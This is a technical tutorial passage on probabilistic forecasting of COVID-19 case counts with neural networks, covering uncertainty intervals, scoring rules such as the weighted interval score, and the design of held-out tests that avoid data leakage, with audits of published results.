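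The number of days should be counted from the last major change in testing or immunity. If a region has 1,000 days of counts but stopped free testing two months ago, it has only about 60 days by this count, which puts it closer to the first row than to the last.

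## Stating uncertainty and scoring it

Suppose two forecasters both predict 1,000 cases in a city next week. The first gives a 50% prediction interval of 900 to 1,150 and a 95% interval of 700 to 1,600. The second gives wider intervals of 850 to 1,250 and 500 to 2,000. If the city has enough contact tracers for 1,600 cases a week, the chance of exceeding that limit is 2.5% under the first forecast and between 2.5% and 25% under the second. A city that receives only the number 1,000 doesn't know this risk when deciding whether to hire more tracers.

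### How a network produces a distribution

One way is to have the network output the parameters of a probability distribution. For counts the usual choice is the negative binomial, with mean $\mu$ and size $\theta$:

$$P(y)=\frac{\Gamma(y+\theta)}{\Gamma(\theta)\,y!}\left(\frac{\theta}{\theta+\mu}\right)^{\theta}\left(\frac{\mu}{\theta+\mu}\right)^{y},\qquad \text{variance}=\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{\theta}.$$

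Training minimizes $-\ln P(y)$ for the observed counts. For a negative binomial distribution with mean $\mu=1{,}000$ and dispersion $\theta=10$, the 95% interval runs from about 480 to 1,710. A Poisson distribution with the same mean has a variance equal to that mean, so its interval is only 938 to 1,062, far too narrow for most case series.

A second way needs no assumption about the distribution's shape. The network outputs several quantiles, and training minimizes the quantile loss, also called pinball loss. For a quantile $q$ at level $\tau$ it is

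$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.9$, the loss is 180 for an outcome 200 cases above $q$ and 20 for an outcome 200 cases below it. Raising $q$ by one case therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 whenever the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.1 whenever it is lower. These changes balance when 90% of outcomes fall below $q$, which is the definition of the 0.9 quantile. *County augmented transformer for COVID-19 state hospitalizations prediction* (Er, Yang and Zhao, 2023) uses a network that outputs 23 quantiles for each week.

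Quantiles estimated separately can cross, so that the 0.9 quantile, for example, ends up below the 0.8 quantile. *Beyond expectation* (2018) found that training one network on all the levels together largely solves this. Another remedy is to have the network output non-negative gaps between successive quantiles and add them up.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. Suppose five networks each predict a negative binomial distribution of size 10, with means of 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100. The variance of the combined forecast is the average of the five variances, about 101,500, plus the variance of the five means, 5,000. The spread of the means makes up less than 5% of the total variance, so an interval based on that spread alone would be much too narrow.

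Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network. It switches off a few percent of the network's weights at random, makes a forecast, and repeats this many times. The spread of these forecasts depends partly on the share of weights switched off, which the forecaster chooses.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states in 2020. The network corrected forecasts from GLEAM, a large epidemic simulation. The table gives results for forecasts one week ahead.

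| Method | Mean absolute error | Average width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile outputs | 36.6 | 191 |
| Dropout, 5% | 34.3 | 48 |
| 25 networks on resampled data | 32.6 | 32 |
| 25 sets of weights drawn by Bayesian sampling | 29.7 | 47 |

The resampled networks' intervals extended only 16 deaths either side of the centre on average, while the average error was 33. Their 90% and 95% intervals were the same width, probably because 25 forecasts are too few to distinguish the two levels. *DeepGLEAM* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports the same figures but describes leaving out only one training example per network, which would make the 25 networks nearly identical. The first paper describes leaving out half of the data. The quantile outputs had the largest error of the four methods but by far the most realistic intervals.

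None of these methods can anticipate a change in transmission that has no precedent in the training data.

| Method | Source of the spread | What it misses when transmission changes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial output | Scatter of past counts around the predicted mean | The mean itself is now wrong |
| Quantile outputs | Outcomes that followed similar inputs | Outcomes that never followed such inputs before |
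| Ensemble | Disagreement between networks | Errors that all the networks share |
| Dropout sampling | One network's sensitivity to losing weights | The same shared errors, and usually reporting noise too |
| Conformal adjustment | Past forecast errors | The first weeks of the change, before new errors are known |

### Adjusting intervals from past errors

Conformal adjustment works with any forecasting model, including one that outputs a single number. Suppose a model has made 19 past forecasts, and the 18th smallest error is 350 cases. A new forecast of 1,000 cases then gets a 90% interval of 650 to 1,350. If the new error is equally likely to take any rank among all 20 errors, it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest past error.

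That condition, called exchangeability, fails in epidemics because errors are smaller in a quiet summer than in a winter wave, and successive errors are correlated. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) left out conformal methods for this reason. *TREA-Net* (2026), a paper on dengue, uses a conformal method that updates its list of errors as new ones arrive. According to *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), the guarantee behind that method still assumes that the distribution of errors stays the same over time.

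Adaptive methods drop the assumption and react to misses. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, describe a simple rule for the half-width $q_t$ of an interval:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the intended share of misses. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=50$ cases, a miss adds 45 cases to the half-width and a hit removes 5.

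The rule guarantees the right coverage in the long run for any series with bounded errors, but the guarantee is weak over short periods. If no error exceeds $b$, the share of misses over $T$ forecasts differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(b+\eta)/(\eta T)$. With $\eta$ at a tenth of $b$, this bound is $11/T$, so guaranteeing coverage within five percentage points of the target would take 220 weekly forecasts, or more than four years. The rule also reacts late, since the error of a four-week-ahead forecast is known only four weeks later.

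Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore added a second model that predicts the next error from past forecasts, cases and deaths in all 50 states. They applied the full method to the US hub's combined forecast of deaths in California, four weeks ahead. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, deaths fell outside the hub's 80% intervals eight times and outside the adjusted intervals three times. Other states' errors helped predict California's because the wave reached them at about the same time, but they would not help in a local surge.

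*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) tested an adaptive method for setting prediction intervals on US county case counts, one week ahead. In four large urban counties, the method's coverage stayed near the 90% target, while the coverage of unadapted intervals drifted from it. However, coverage was measured over 200 days, long enough that fewer misses in easier weeks could offset the misses in a rising wave.

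Their prediction sets may also be useless in practice. Each set contains every count for which the model's error, divided by the error of repeating last week's count, would be below a threshold. If last week's count was 1,000, the forecast is 1,100 and the threshold is 2, the set contains every number except those between 900 and 1,033. Before any adaptation, if repeating last week's count was recently more accurate than the model in more than a tenth of counties, the threshold exceeds 1 and the set has no upper limit.

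Adapting each interval separately can also make intervals cross, so that the 80% interval reaches beyond the 90% one. The US hub rejects such forecasts. In *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, Li and Rodríguez (2024) found that the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues gave no valid set of intervals for influenza until they sorted the limits. They trained a network to set the widths from past errors and added a penalty for crossing. On COVID-19 admissions in 2021–22, with only ten weeks of training data, the network's coverage approached the targets sooner than the other methods' coverage did. On some other data sets, its intervals were wider than those of the other methods.

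### Scores for a single number

For $n$ forecasts $\hat y_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the common scores are

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2},$$

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_i\frac{|\hat y_i-y_i|}{y_i},\qquad \text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}.$$

The denominator of MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, is the average change from one period to the next in the $T$ training observations.

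An invented example with three countries shows how far these scores can disagree.

| | Large country | Medium country | Small country | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | | | |
| Model A | 110,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 3,333 | 5,774 | 3% |
| Model B | 105,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 2,010 | 2,944 | 135% |

Model A's forecasts are exactly right in two countries and 10% off in the third, yet model B has the lower MAE and RMSE. The large country contributes 96% of model B's squared error. Model A has the lower MAPE, but three quarters of model B's MAPE comes from the small country, where its forecast was off by 30 cases. MAPE would be undefined if a country reported zero cases.

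MAPE also favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can never be more than 100% wrong. If cases are equally likely to be 500 or 2,000, forecasting 500 gives an expected error of 37.5% and forecasting 2,000 gives 150%. By contrast, the best forecast under MAE is the median, and under RMSE it is the mean.

MASE removes the effect of a country's size but depends on how much counts changed in the training period. Suppose weekly counts changed by 50 on average in training and by 400 in the test period. A forecast with an MAE of 200 then has a MASE of 4, which looks poor, although its error is half that of repeating the last count. Dividing the MAE by the error of repeating the last count over the same test weeks avoids this problem.

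### The interval score and the WIS

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score the intervals that forecast hubs collect. Their scores follow from the quantile loss. A central interval from $l$ to $u$ with probability $1-\alpha$ consists of two quantiles, at levels $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$. If the outcome lies inside, the two quantile losses add up to

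$$\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(y-l)+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(u-y)=\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(u-l).$$

If the outcome is above $u$, the sum is $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(u-l)+(y-u)$, and the case below $l$ is the mirror image. Multiplying by $2/\alpha$ gives the interval score:

$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac2\alpha\max(0,\,l-y)+\frac2\alpha\max(0,\,y-u).$$

The first term is the interval's width, and the others are penalties that apply when the observed count falls outside the interval. Each case by which the count misses a 95% interval adds 40 to the score, compared with 4 for a 50% interval. On Wu and colleagues' one-week forecasts, the average 95% interval score was 413 for the quantile outputs, 790 for dropout and 857 for the resampled networks.

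The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the median $m$ with $K$ intervals:

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

The weights $\alpha_k/2$ undo the earlier multiplication, so the WIS is twice the average quantile loss over all $2K+1$ quantiles. Training a network on quantile loss at the hub's quantile levels therefore minimizes the hub's score. With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between the whole predicted distribution and the outcome. For a single-number forecast, the WIS equals the absolute error.

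Now suppose the city reports 1,800 cases. For the first forecast,

$$\text{IS}_{0.5}=250+4\times650=2{,}850,\qquad \text{IS}_{0.05}=900+40\times200=8{,}900,$$

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{0.5\times800+0.25\times2{,}850+0.025\times8{,}900}{2.5}=534.$$

The same calculation for the second forecast gives 435. The table splits both scores into their parts.

| Contribution to the WIS | First forecast | Second forecast (wider) |
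|---|---|---|
| Distance from the median | 160 | 160 |
| Width of the two intervals | 34 | 55 |
| Outcome above the 50% interval | 260 | 220 |
| Outcome above the 95% interval | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 534 | 435 |

The second forecast's extra width adds 21 to its score but reduces its penalties by 120, mostly because its 95% interval contains the outcome. It would score worse than the first forecast for any outcome between about 698 and 1,202. At 1,000 cases, for example, it scores 55 and the first forecast scores 34. If every week had either 1,000 or 1,800 cases, the second forecast would have the better average score only if more than 17.5% of weeks had 1,800.

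A single outcome isn't enough to tell which forecaster judged the uncertainty correctly, so the scores have to be averaged over many forecasts. The weighted interval score (WIS) is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe in. Widening every interval as a precaution makes the average score worse if the original intervals were right.

*EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater data, calls the WIS the de facto standard for epidemic forecasts, but its formula as printed applies the weight $\alpha_k/2$ only to the interval width. That would give the first forecast a score of 4,914 instead of 534. Recomputing one score by hand is a useful check before comparing scores across papers.

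The main alternative is the logarithmic score, $\ln P(y)$, for which higher is better. A network with a negative binomial output already maximizes it during training. Bracher and colleagues compare two such distributions for an outcome of 190, one with mean 60 and size 4 and the other with mean 80 and size 10. The first has the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider spread gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second has the better WIS (88.9 against 105.3, as recalculated by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) in *Correction*) because its quantiles are closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the second forecast and 118 with the first. The log score can't be calculated from a set of intervals, and a single outcome with a predicted probability of zero makes it negative infinity.

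### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside an interval, and for a well-calibrated 90% interval it should be close to 90%. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of calibration. With 20 outcomes, even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals have a 13% chance of missing four or more if the misses are independent. Misses in an epidemic are not independent, because one unexpected surge can push dozens of regions outside their intervals in the same week.

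Coverage also does not measure how wide the intervals are. A forecaster could reach exactly 95% by giving an interval from zero to infinity in 19 weeks out of 20 and one that cannot contain the true count in the remaining week. Papers should report coverage with the average width and a proper score, as *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) does. They should also give separate figures for weeks when cases are rising and falling, because 100% coverage in quiet months can offset poor coverage in surges, when real case forecasts have missed most often.

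### Scores relative to a baseline

A WIS of 435 cases is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the week was to predict. Dividing it by another forecast's score on the same targets gives a ratio, where a value below 1 means a better score than the other forecast. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) used the local hub's combined forecast as the divisor for two-week-ahead case forecasts in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. The ratio was 0.89 for predictions by a small group of researchers and volunteers and 1.40 for an epidemic model, even though the group's intervals were too narrow. A few very large misses dominated the averages, so the spread of the scores is also worth checking.

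Ratios are unfair if one model skipped the difficult weeks. Hubs therefore compare models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both submitted. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* gives the formula for a model's relative score among $M$ models:

$$\text{rWIS}_i=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\text{mean WIS of model } i}{\text{mean WIS of model } j}\right)^{1/M}.$$

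If three models have mean scores of 80, 100 and 125 on the same forecasts, their relative scores are 0.8, 1 and 1.25. Adding a very poor model would lower all three relative scores, so it is best to divide each one by the baseline's.

### Scoring on the log scale

Places and weeks with many cases dominate the average WIS, a weakness it shares with MAE. Bracher and colleagues consider this reasonable, since predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than predicting 2 when 4 occur. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues object that such an average gives almost no weight to a missed upswing that starts from low numbers, when a warning may be most useful. They propose calculating the WIS from the logarithms of the forecast quantiles and the outcome.

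If a count grows from $y_0$ at an average rate $r$ for a time $t$, it reaches $y_0e^{rt}$. For a forecast with growth rate $\hat r$, the error on the log scale is

$$|\ln\hat y-\ln y|=t\,|\hat r-r|,$$

so it measures the error in growth, whatever the size of the epidemic. Suppose one forecast gives 100 cases when 200 occur, and another gives 20,000 at a peak when 10,000 occur. The absolute errors are 100 and 10,000. On the log scale both are 0.69, which over two weeks means a growth rate wrong by 0.35 a week.

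Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models from the European hub on forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022, after removing about 13% of the case observations as anomalies. For two-week-ahead case forecasts, the WIS of the hub's combined forecast rose roughly as the predicted median to the power 0.877. A target of 100,000 cases therefore counted about 3,200 times as much as a target of 10. After the log transformation, the smaller target counted about twice as much as the larger one. The combined forecast still ranked first, but a model that often overshot peaks moved up, and the baseline moved down because its intervals often included values near zero.

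This method is weakest for small counts. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every value before taking logs, which makes an interval from 0 to 20 cases as wide as one from 1,000 to about 21,000. Adding 10 instead reduces the problem but also makes the score less sensitive to growth at low counts. Logs need to be taken before scoring, because the log of a WIS value is not a proper score. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, it favoured intervals that were too narrow.

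### Matching the score to the decision

| Decision | Suitable score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many staff or supplies a country needs | WIS in cases | The cost grows with the number of cases missed |
| When to act on early growth | WIS on the log scale | A missed doubling counts fully even at low numbers |
| Which method to use in countries of very different sizes | WIS on the log scale, with a ratio to the baseline for each country | No single country decides the result |
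| Whether to rely on a published range | Coverage and width, separately for rising and falling weeks | A good overall average can hide failures in surges |
| How to avoid outcomes that the forecast made almost impossible | Log score | One such outcome outweighs many good forecasts |
| How much to order when shortage and surplus have different costs | Quantile loss at one level | It can match the two costs exactly |

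Suppose a health service orders one course of antiviral treatment per expected case, and a missing course costs nine times as much as an unused one. The best order is the 0.9 quantile of the forecast, because $9/(9+1)=0.9$, and the quantile loss at that level is proportional to the money lost.

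## Designing a test on held-out data

A good score is evidence of forecasting skill only if the model had no information about the weeks used for scoring. Even if those weeks are deleted from the training file, information about them can enter through smoothing, scaling, later revisions and the researchers' own choices.

### Setting up the test

The first step is to write down what the model will predict, before running it. A complete target might be "weekly new cases by report date in this city, one to four weeks ahead, as they stand eight weeks after publication". The eight-week cutoff matters because counts change after they first appear, and each forecast must be scored against one fixed value. Researchers who choose the horizon after seeing the results can choose the one at which their model did best.

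The second step is to split the data by date. With three years of data, a forecaster could train on the first 18 months, use the next six to choose the network's size and stopping point, and test on the last 12. The training examples for a forecast can include only those whose targets are known when the forecast is made. A four-week-ahead example whose input ends on 1 March has its target on 29 March, so it can't help train a network for a forecast made on 15 March. For a forecast made at time $T$ with horizon $h$, the newest training input ends at $T-h$.

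A rolling-origin test starts at the first date in the test period, called the first origin. The forecaster loads the data vintage for that date, repeats the whole preparation, refits the model and saves a forecast for every horizon. The forecaster then moves the origin forward a week and repeats these steps. Wang and colleagues describe such a test for SL-BiLEM, with horizons of 7, 14 and 28 days. The training data can either grow with each origin or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest weeks. Refitting once a month is fine if the forecaster would also do that in live use.

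### One date, many dates, or forecasts made in advance

A hypothetical wave shows why the number of forecast origins matters. A town reports 200, 240, 290, 350, 420, 480, 500, 470, 400, 320, 250 and 200 cases in 12 successive weeks. One model assumes that the latest weekly growth rate will continue, and the baseline repeats the latest count. Both forecast two weeks ahead from each of weeks 3 to 10.

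| Origins | Mean error, growth model | Mean error, last-value baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3–4 (growth) | 17 | 130 |
| Weeks 5–7 (around the peak) | 135 | 63 |
| Weeks 8–10 (decline) | 47 | 140 |
| All eight | 72 | 109 |

A paper with a single hold-out reports only one of these eight comparisons. From week 10, the growth model misses by 5 cases and the baseline by 120. From week 6, the growth model misses by 157 and the baseline by 10. A paper could accurately report either result, depending on which week it used. The rolling test shows that the growth model follows a trend well but fails when the trend turns, which a health department would want to know before relying on it.

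A rolling test on old data still has a weakness, because the researchers know how the epidemic went. Someone who remembers the Omicron wave may prefer a network that reacts quickly to growth, however the data are split by date.

Forecasts registered in advance avoid this problem. A team submits them with a time stamp before anyone knows the outcome, as the forecast hubs require, so the inputs can't include later data revisions and nobody can adjust the model to the test weeks. But the evidence takes months to collect and covers only what the epidemic does in that time, which may not include a surge. Registration also doesn't prevent a team from submitting many models and reporting only the best one. It makes sense to reject weak models with a rolling test, then use registered forecasts to confirm the one that is left.

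### Baselines and paired scores

Daily forecasts need two baselines. The last-value baseline is $\hat y_{T+h}=y_T$. The same-weekday baseline repeats the latest count for the same day of the week:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=y_{T+h-7\lceil h/7\rceil},$$

where $\lceil h/7\rceil$ means $h/7$ rounded up. A forecast ten days ahead therefore uses the count from four days ago.

Suppose a city reports 1,000 cases every weekday and 400 on Saturdays and Sundays, with no change in the epidemic. A last-value baseline forecast made on a Sunday is wrong by an average of 429 cases a day over the next week, and one made on a Friday is wrong by 171. The same-weekday baseline makes no error from either day. A network that has learned only the weekly reporting pattern would easily beat the last-value baseline but do no better than the same-weekday one. For weekly totals, the two baselines are identical because both repeat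 the previous week's total.

A single unusual day can also make the last-value baseline too easy to beat. Valente (2021), in *Brazil has 198.9 thousand deaths, 7.81 million cases of COVID-19*, reports 70,574 new cases for 17 December 2020, a peak at the time. According to WHO's *COVID-19 Weekly Epidemiological Update* (2020), Brazil had 326,751 cases in the week to 20 December, or about 46,700 a day. In the week to 3 January it had 252,018, or about 36,000 a day (WHO, 2021). A baseline that repeated 70,574 for the two weeks after 17 December would have been about 30,000 cases a day too high, so almost any model forecasting from that date would have beaten it.

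The comparison between the model and the baseline should be paired, which means subtracting the model's score from the baseline's score for the same origin and target, then averaging the differences across origins. Weeks that are hard to forecast are hard for both, so pairing removes their effect. In the town's wave, the growth model beats the baseline by an average of 37 cases.

Whether 37 is more than luck depends on how much the differences vary and on how strongly they are correlated. Two-week-ahead forecasts from successive weeks overlap by one week, so one surprise affects both. The usual correction, which the Diebold–Mariano test employs, estimates the standard error of the average difference as

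$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\Big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of origins, $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ weeks apart. For the town, $\gamma_0$ is about 8,470 and $\gamma_1$ about 4,160. Ignoring the overlap gives a standard error of 33 cases, and including it gives 46. The lead is smaller than its own standard error, so these eight forecasts don't establish that the growth model is better.

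Even this correction is optimistic because it accounts only for the overlap between forecasts. All eight forecast origins fall in one wave, and the result could reverse in a wave with a sharper peak. If a national surge causes large forecast errors in 50 states in the same week, the forecaster should average the 50 differences and count the average as one week of evidence.

### How later information gets in

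Splitting the days at random is the most obvious way to leak test data into training, and it tests interpolation instead of forecasting. If a study draws 20% of days at random for testing, 96% of the test days have at least one neighbouring day in the training data, and 64% have both. When a network learns from overlapping windows, a count it has to predict in the test may even appear among its training inputs. The usual signs of a random split are a missing forecast date or an error that doesn't grow with the horizon.

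Centred smoothing leaks the next few days' case counts into a model's input. Suppose a city has had 1,000 cases a day for weeks and jumps to 1,700 a day from tomorrow. Today's centred seven-day average already includes three of the higher days, so it is 1,300, and a model that receives it has 43% of the jump in its latest input. Its forecasts will be suspiciously good for three days and then get much worse, and they may change direction before the reported counts do. Splitting a series into slow and fast components causes a similar leak if the researchers do it before setting the test weeks aside.

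Scaling by the highest count in the full series also leaks information from the test period. If that count falls in the test period and no scaled test value exceeds 1, the scaling used the test data.

Tuning on the test weeks is harder to detect. If 20 equally good networks have test errors that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10%, the best will appear about 19% better than average, and a paper that reports only that one will seem to have found an improvement. Early stopping based on the test loss introduces the same bias. Automated searches make the problem worse because they try many more candidates. A warning sign is a paper that divides its data into only training and test sets, with no separate data for choosing the number of layers, window length and stopping point.

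Using cumulative counts makes every method look more accurate by shrinking percentage errors, although it doesn't cause data leakage. A forecast of no new cases in India from 18 to 31 December 2020 would have put the final cumulative total only 3% too low. A high correlation between predicted and actual cumulative totals is equally uninformative, since both can only rise.

Pretrained forecasting models raise a newer problem, since their training data may include the test period. A model released in 2026 could have been trained on the case series of 2020–22 from a public collection. The leak can also be indirect. TimesFM was trained mostly on Wikipedia page views, and views of pages about COVID-19 could reveal when waves occurred even if the training data contained no case counts. If a model does much better on dates before its training data end than on dates after, memorized data are a likely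 explanation, although the epidemic may also have become harder to predict. Testing only on later dates avoids the leak, but few countries still report case counts reliably, so there are little data to test on.

### How much revisions can flatter a model

Suppose a state reports 700 hospital admissions by the forecast deadline and later revises the figure to 1,000. The next week's final figure is 1,020. A forecast that repeats the latest count would miss by 320 if made in real time, but by only 20 if tested a year later on the revised data.

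In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (August 2026), Bracher and Funk measured the effect of such leakage on one of six case studies in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which Aygün and colleagues published in *Nature* earlier that year. Aygün and colleagues' system, ERA, combines large language models with a tree search to write programs that do well on a chosen score. In the case study, these programs forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories over the 2024/25 season, zero to three weeks ahead. Their mean weighted interval score was 25.9, which was 11% better than the 29.1 of the combined forecast from CDC's hub.

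The hub's teams used the data available each week, while ERA used the revised data. Bracher and Funk obtained the forecasts from Aygün and colleagues and grouped the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the last available count later changed. For each group, they divided ERA's mean score by the hub's, so a value below 1 means ERA did better.

| Later revision of the last count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's score relative to the hub's |
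|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| 25–380% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

The two were equal where the data hardly changed, but ERA seemed 31% better where the last count changed by more than a quarter. Sorting by the number of admissions added or removed gives similar results, with a ratio of 1.01 for changes of at most one admission and 0.81 for changes of more than 25.

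The nine largest revisions account for 20% of the total difference in scores between the hub and ERA. In those nine cases, the hub's forecasts started from badly wrong counts and had a mean score of 189, compared with 88 for ERA's. One forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounts for 28% of the total difference, and counts from holiday weeks are especially prone to revision.

Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the improvement. They are probably right, but sorting the results by revision size is a less direct test than rerunning ERA on the old vintages. The gain doesn't rise steadily with the size of the revision, and ERA still leads by 7% without the group with the largest relative revisions. States and weeks with small revisions may also differ in other ways, such as how hard they are to forecast. Still, the equal scores on unrevised data are strong evidence, because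 a model with a real 11% advantage should have kept some of it there.

The method may still be good. Bracher and Funk call it impressive that ERA matched the hub. A revised version, which combines several models instead of selecting one, submitted forecasts in real time in the 2025/26 season and came first for all three diseases it covered. This result does not validate the earlier comparison, because both the method and the season were different.

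The study also notes that a rival probably had different data if its forecasts don't join up with the history on the chart. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the hub's forecasts for Washington DC and Puerto Rico repeatedly start at a different level from the curve of past admissions. Bracher and Funk recommend testing against hubs in real time. For tests on past seasons, they suggest archived data vintages and EpiBenchmark, a new tool that saves a fixed copy of the data for scoring.

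### An audit of one 14-day test

Saini and Singh also tested their neural network operator on the last 14 days of 2020, which they had held out. They reported root mean squared errors of 20,919 cases a day for India, 186,720 for the United States, 87.7 for China and 43,336 for Brazil. They write that the India result confirms the operator "generalizes well to unseen temporal samples".

The paper's formula can't have produced these errors. It compares each held-out count with the operator's value at the same node, but the operator's sum still includes the held-out counts. The operator's value at each node equals the count there, so the error would be zero. With the paper's 100 steps for the year, many days fall between nodes, but the operator's values would then lie on straight lines between nearby counts, and the errors would still be small.

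The reported error of 20,919 is large compared with India's daily counts. The Quint (2020) reported 24,010 new cases for 17 December, the last day before the held-out period. Over the next 14 days, the counts ranged from 16,432 (Udayavani, *COVID-19*, 2020) to 26,624 (The Quint, *India Records Spike of Over 26k COVID Cases*). Any forecast within that range would have missed by at most 10,192 on any day. The reported error is 94% of the average count over those days, 22,151.

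An error of that size would be expected if the operator had no values after 17 December. Its nodes are about 3.6 days apart, and counting back from 31 December puts the last node with a value on 16 December. The value there is about 25,000, between the 26,382 that IIT Madras gives for 16 December and the 24,010 of 17 December. The operator's output then falls in a straight line to about 14,600 on 18 December, 7,600 on the 19th and under 1,000 on the 20th. It is zero from 21 December.

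The table compares the errors this would produce with those of simpler forecasts. The calculation uses the health ministry's daily announcements, because the WHO total that TASS quotes for 28 December (10,207,871) is the same as the ministry's. For three pairs of days, the news reports give only the two-day total, so the calculation assigns half to each day.

| Forecast for India, 18–31 December 2020 | Root mean squared error |
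|---|---|
| Repeat the count of 17 December | about 3,300 |
| Repeat the latest count for the same weekday | about 6,000 |
| Operator without the held-out values | 20,900–21,000 |
| Error reported in the paper | 20,919 |
| Zero cases every day | about 22,300 |

The operator's error is given as a range because the series could start on any date from 1 to 4 January. If the last node were on 17 December, the error would be about 20,500. The figure for the same-weekday baseline is approximate because it uses an average for 11 to 14 December. India's cases had been falling since September, so repeating the more recent count worked better than repeating the count from a week earlier.

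The US result fits too. WHO reports over 1.65 million US cases for the week to 20 December and 1,325,424 for the week to 3 January, unchanged from the week before. If every day's count equalled the average for its week, a forecast of zero would have an error of about 200,000, and the operator without the held-out values would have an error of 185,000 to 187,000. The paper reports 186,720. Day-to-day variation would change these estimates somewhat, so the close match is partly luck.

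For Brazil, a forecast of zero has an error of about 40,700 when calculated from weekly averages. The reported error is higher, at 43,336. Large differences between weekdays could explain the gap, but confirming this would require the daily counts. The error for China has not been checked. WHO also corrects earlier days in its daily file (WHO, 2020), so the file that Saini and Singh used may differ slightly from the counts announced in 2020.

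The operator therefore most likely fell to zero within three days of the start of the held-out period and stayed there. This is an inference from two countries, and the paper does not describe how the held-out values were excluded. Setting them to zero before applying the formula would produce the same curve. In either case, the reported errors mainly measure how many cases each country had. Saini and Singh attribute China's low error to "a more stationary regime", but a forecast of almost zero always has a small error in a country that reports few cases. For India, repeating the last count would have been about six times as accurate.

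### A checklist for reading a paper

The first three checks need only the paper's results and a chart of the counts. They would have been enough to find the problem in the 14-day test. The others usually require the methods section or the code.

| Check | What counts against the paper |
|---|---|
| What does the model predict, and how far ahead? | Cumulative or smoothed counts, or no stated horizon |
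| How large is the error compared with the average count in the test period? | They are about equal, as for a forecast of zero |
| Does the model beat repeating the last count and the same weekday's count? | Only other complicated models appear in the comparison |
| How many forecast dates are there, and do they include growth, a peak and a decline? | One hold-out, or a test period without a turning point |
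| Which dates did the researchers use to choose the settings? | No validation period, or a "best" model chosen by its test error |
| What did they do before separating the test data? | Random splitting, smoothing, or scaling on the full series |
| Which data vintage did each forecast use? | A file from years later, especially if the rivals forecast in real time |
| Were all the extra inputs available on the forecast date? | Recorded mobility, weather or policy from the target week |
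| When do a pretrained model's training data end? | After the test period begins, or no date given |
| Is the lead larger than its standard error? | Overlapping weeks or neighbouring regions treated as independent |

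## What published comparisons show

The best evidence on case forecasting comes from forecasts that teams submitted before anyone knew the outcome. Lopez and colleagues scored about 9.7 million of these from the US hub, made by 24 teams between July 2020 and December 2021. Most teams did worse than the last-value baseline. Some later benchmarks on past data instead rank a simple baseline near the bottom, and much of the disagreement comes from how the studies set up their tests.

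### US case forecasts in real time

Of the 9.7 million forecasts, 97% are for counties, 280,132 are for states and territories, and 5,136 are for the whole country. All three sets cover the same 73 weeks, so the forecasts were tested mainly on the winter wave of 2020–21, the Delta wave and the start of Omicron. The hub had received 15 million forecasts from 67 teams, and the study left out teams that covered too few places or fewer than half of the weeks.

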